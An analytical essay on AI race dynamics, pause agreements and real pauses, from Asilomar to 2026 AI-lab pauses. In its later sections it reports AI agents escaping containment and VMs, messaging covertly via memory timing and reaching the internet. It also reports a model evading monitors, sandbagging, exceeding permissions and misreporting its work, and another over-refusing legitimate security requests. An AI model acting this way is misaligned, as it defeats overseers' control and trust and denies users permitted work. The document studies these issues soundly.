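In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can cut safety to improve their chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes three versions of the model, in which teams know nothing about anyone's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded, surprisingly, that more knowledge makes disaster more likely, because a team that sees a rival close behind must cut safety to stay ahead.

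*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that those who are losing face a similar pressure. Its findings are exploratory. Each participant's risk affected only that participant, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a disaster would harm everyone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that information can make a race safer. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. They can either race or keep pace with safety research ("pacing").

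In one of their examples, profits grow at a rate of 1 per unit of time if both firms race and 0.5 if both pace. Racing together therefore gains 0.5 in growth, and is worthwhile only if it brings a hazard below 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, 1 instead of 0.5. This leads to three cases:

- If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects.
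- If it is above 1, pacing is stable and permanent racing by both firms is not.

At a hazard equivalent to 0.9, pacing together is worth about 16 percent more to each firm than racing, but a leader that slows down alone does slightly worse than if it had kept racing.

So a greater danger favours restraint, the opposite of Tan's conclusion. The conclusions differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader who pauses reduces the danger, at least until the other firm catches up, and the other firm also wants to survive. Their model seems closer than Tan's, which has a single, final launch, to a race between companies that release a series of AI models. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, and the leader races on even under the pacing strategy.

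Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other does. If firms can observe only the models their rivals have released, and releases lag behind development, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle case, firms keep pacing only if this lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies and report on unreleased models.

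Both results about information make sense because the models differ in how often competitors choose. In Armstrong's model each team chooses once, so it can only use what it learns about a rival to adjust its own corner-cutting. When firms choose repeatedly, they can also respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating themselves, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Tan expects perfect monitoring to calm the early part of a race but set off a sprint near the end, when a lagging party sees that it is about to lose.

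### How long can an agreement last?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to stop improving their most capable AI. In his main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly continued after the leader stopped. This is the same 12-month period that limited the delay in his earlier calculation. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and less remains to be learned as the gap closes.

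During the agreement, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The later the follower starts to cheat, the faster it can therefore catch up. It would need 8.6 months to catch up after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

Gan then works out when cheating pays:

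1. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1.
2. Cheating therefore does not pay if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent.
3. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must find cheating sooner to keep this chance at 32 percent, so monitoring costs more.
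4. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost, monitoring reaches this limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting after cheating is found takes two months | 10.9 |
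| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement effectively lasts the full three years of the planned pause. After month 31.8, a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

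These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. His other calculations put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 percent, much higher than these payoffs assume. At that risk, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The agreement would work only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, to month 10.4. In his lower-risk case, the gain from cooperating is so small that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

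He also assumes that overtaking the leader is decisive, but in his own simulation a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, who then restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Even if a 32 percent chance of being caught in time discourages cheating, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time.

The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It depends on growing computing power, so it would stop operating in this model if an agreement also froze the supply of chips, as MIRI's proposed off switch could do.

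### Spending a lead on safety

Some people think the best answer to competition is to get well ahead and then use the lead to make AI safe. A lead lowers r for as long as it lasts. In the running example at L = 300, waiting is better if the lead has at least a 90 percent chance of lasting until the research is finished. At L = 1,000, it is better if that chance is at least 39 percent.

In Gan's simulations, if the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and puts its research effort into safety, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. A 12-month pause by both countries would do only slightly better, at 27 percent. The lead is also worth protecting, because halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower would allow a pause of about 15 months and lower the risk to 18 percent.

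These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, such as by defensive action. If the follower's AI can still cause a catastrophe afterwards, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Using the lead too late can also increase the risk. For example, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader near the end and the follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous.

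A leader may also prefer keeping its lead to waiting. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a racing lab would accept a month of delay only if the delay cut the hazard by 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the reduction that would justify the same delay under a common rule. This assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 percent, the lab requires a cut of 1.7 percent, still about seven times as much as under a common rule.

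The length of a leader's head start is uncertain. Gan's six-month lead is the midpoint of a four-to-eight-month range, which is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Comparing released models would not resolve this uncertainty, because a company's best system may still be secret.

Even a short lead could be useful if safety research progresses fastest at the start. In Bostrom's scenario for a finished system, four months of research would remove about 30 percent of the risk, and a year would remove about 43 percent. A year's lead would be much less useful if research removed a steady 5 percent of the risk each year.

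## What have real pauses and staged releases achieved?

Biologists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974, the US government suspended funding for some virus research in 2014, and AI companies paused training and held back models in 2026. The same four questions apply to each case:

- What did people hold back?
- What did they hope to learn or build in the meantime?
- Who could act on the results?
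- What would allow the work to go on?

Delay alone gains nothing in the running example, so a pause without a good answer to the second question needs some other justification.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics. The second would use bacteria to copy DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Other uses of the method could continue.

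The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and to postpone a few experiments. One safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines for the research it funded.

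The seven-month moratorium produced little new evidence about the danger. Scientists used the time to agree on rules and think of safeguards, and the evidence came afterwards, from experiments under those rules. In one, NIH researchers in a high-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and several more times in the early 1980s. Most of the learning therefore came from doing the research, during a long and careful first stage after the short pause.

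Nearly everyone able to do recombinant DNA experiments worked at a university or public institute, so NIH could enforce the rules on most American researchers by threatening to withdraw their funding. Few of these researchers had a product to sell. In "Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured" (2008), Berg warned that it would be too late for a similar approach once corporate scientists dominated a field.

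Berg also noted that decades of experiments had caused no reported disaster. A clean record under strict rules could mean that the rules worked or that the experiments were never dangerous. The later record is more informative, because the number of experiments grew enormously while NIH loosened the rules. So the moratorium probably prevented little harm, but it may still have been the right decision. At L = 1,000 in the running example, waiting for the test is right even though the technology turns out to be safe 98 percent of the time.

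### The pause in gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, often to find out how it might become more dangerous in nature. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It also asked everyone already doing such work to stop voluntarily. NIH later exempted some projects.

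The government wanted a way to decide which experiments to fund. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, studied the risks and benefits, and an advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small part of the research needed extra review. In December 2017, the health department introduced that review and lifted the pause. But Gryphon could compare the risks of different experiments better than it could estimate the likelihood of an accident, because there was so little data on laboratory accidents. When the pause ended after three years, the government had a review procedure but still did not know how likely an accident was, which was the most important number. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written a stricter policy.

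A pause of this kind can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything. Laboratory accidents can happen for as long as the work continues, so stopping a project for three years avoids three years of possible accidents. Nobody knows how much risk this pause avoided. It stopped only federal funding, and laboratories in other countries or with private funding could continue the work.

### Anthropic drops a pledge and holds back a model

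In 2023, AI companies began to publish rules for when they would pause development. These documents, often called scaling policies, list abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company should have before it continues. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued.

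The running example supports this reasoning under some conditions. At L = 1,000, someone who thinks a rival has more than a 61 percent chance of deploying during the wait should not wait. But the decision to pause now depends on Anthropic's own judgments about danger and about competitors.

In April 2026, Anthropic nevertheless held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that build or protect important systems. They could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool, while Anthropic worked on safeguards for a wider release. This was mainly a hedge, since repairing the flaws is useful whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. The hedge's value depends on how many flaws the defenders fixed before someone else built a comparable model, which nobody has established.

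### OpenAI's four decisions

OpenAI slowed its work in August and September 2026, after AI agents from several companies escaped from test environments or entered other organisations' systems without permission. Two of its decisions concerned reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward.

| Decision | What OpenAI held back | What it wanted to learn or build | Condition for going on |
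|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | RL training of models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Better isolation and monitoring, evidence of good behaviour | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Staged release of GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cybersecurity abilities, except for a small group of testers | Whether safeguards can stop misuse without blocking too much legitimate work | OpenAI's judgment that access can widen |
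| September pause | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Remaining ways out of the training environment | Repairs and stronger containment |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Why the model had become worse at staying within its permissions | Meeting OpenAI's safety and alignment standards |

In all four cases, OpenAI could act on what it learned, an advantage over an advisory board that can only make recommendations. OpenAI also decided what counted as having learned enough.

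### What OpenAI did before restarting in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring after the pause. OpenAI had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, but now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

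After the two weeks, OpenAI went on with smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls, and used them to gather evidence about how its models behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's largest planned runs stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted once the new requirements, which the company had written during the pause, were in place. The published condition for restarting was that safeguards existed, and it set no limit on the remaining risk.

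OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had insisted it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Models of racing suggest that a company should hesitate to stop alone, but a two-week pause gives a rival little time to get ahead. Anthropic soon changed its position, saying on 31 August in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

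### Releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after judging that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

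Some of the evidence supported that judgment. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of runs. Astra never tried, although a model may hold back simply because it recognizes the trap.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in AISI's simulations. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such attacks in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, since a weaker model may try an attack and fail.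 AISI reported these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed another problem on the day of the release. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misconduct. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, and it also sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tasks. OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

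Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying customers over the following days. A few days may be enough to notice a technical fault, but not a harm that takes months to appear, so this stage provided very little information as a pilot for a catastrophic risk.

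The limit on advanced cybersecurity work lasts longer and is a hedge against misuse, but it also hinders defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra may refuse legitimate security requests, and that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-source model against OpenAI's runaway agents because Anthropic's models refused to help.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model got past its network restrictions during training and reached a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused similar work with its most capable models. It used teams of its AI agents to look for other ways out.

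OpenAI had left some services connected to the outside for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents also escaped from virtual machines, which are supposed to isolate a program from the computer it runs on, and found a way to send each other messages by changing how quickly a processor's memory responded. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

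OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It had repaired the flaws and strengthened its containment, and it continued to train its most capable models on a stored copy of the web. The company said that attacks by its own agents are now part of the evidence it uses to decide whether training can proceed (quoted in ETV Bharat, *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents*, 2026).

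This is the clearest case of a pause in 2026 that produced useful information. OpenAI tested whether a model could escape containment, used a method that could reveal failures, and changed its systems when it found them. But the test covered only whether escape was possible. Finding and closing several escape routes does not show how many remain, or how a model would behave if it found one.

### A release that did not happen

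OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed at the end of September that it would not. In the Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to laziness but didn't quite meet the bar for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. In internal tests, the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

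The improvement and the problem may have the same source, because a model that is more persistent at finishing tasks is less likely to give up at an obstacle, including one put there on purpose. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI stopped the release but will investigate what made the model worse and continue refining it.

Here the tests had real value because their results changed the company's decision. The decision also sacrificed relatively little, since GPT-6 Astra was still available and customers lost only the improvements in the newer version. As in the running example, when people give up less by waiting, a smaller possible loss is enough to justify it. The policy would face a harder test if a rival had just released something much better.

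### Did any of these pauses lower the risk?

OpenAI's faster detection is the best evidence that its pauses helped. In July, OpenAI took about a week to work out that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, according to the dates in its August incident report and later press coverage. On 20 September, Mint reports, monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. That delay still far exceeded the 30-minute limit OpenAI had set in August, though the alarm may not have been serious enough for the limit to apply.

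The escape also happened only about three weeks after the large run restarted, but this is weak evidence that the August pause achieved nothing. Suppose the chance of an escape in any month was 40 percent before the pause. After it, the chance would still be 40 percent if the new safeguards did nothing, and 20 percent if they halved the risk. An escape in the first month would therefore be only twice as likely if the safeguards did nothing.

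A quiet month is weaker evidence still, favouring the view that the safeguards work by only 80 to 60. It would take 11 quiet months in a row to favour that view by more than 20 to 1, and by then OpenAI would be training different models. Some escapes may also go unnoticed for a while. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

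The pauses were too short for general safety research to make much difference. In the fastest stage of Bostrom's scenario, research removes 70 percent of the risk per year. At that rate, research during the two pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, would remove only about 8 percent of the risk. Repairing a known hole in a training environment can reduce risk by more than that in a few days, though mainly the risk of escape. Nobody has shown that the pauses made the models less likely to have harmful goals.

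### Who decides when to go on?

Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak, a technology news site. She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The biologists at Asilomar also wrote their own rules, but NIH then enforced them and could withdraw a researcher's funding. No comparable body decides when an AI company may resume training.

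OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the model had become harder to monitor, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because that model exceeded its permissions and described its work less accurately. Both decisions may have been right, but it is hard for an outsider to predict which bad result will stop a release. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI also hasn't explained what improvements would justify giving models internet access during training again.

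OpenAI answers that it has made the process stricter. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which argues in detail from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

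OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company accepts that the requirements slow its releases. These reviews make it harder for one product team to push a model through, but all of them belong to OpenAI or the foundation connected to it.

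The law provides some outside pressure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks under a California law and the EU's AI Act. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself and says it will update the document as its processes and the regulations change.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed moving part of the decision outside the companies. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" set out three steps: evaluators from independent organisations inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Independent evaluators can reveal a problem, but the company still decides what to do about it. The second step would address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, since a company has less to lose by pausing if it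 knows its rivals will slow down too.

The White House accord of 29 September relies more on checks within each company. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor who found a serious danger could warn the company but could not use the accord to force the company to stop.

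On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.
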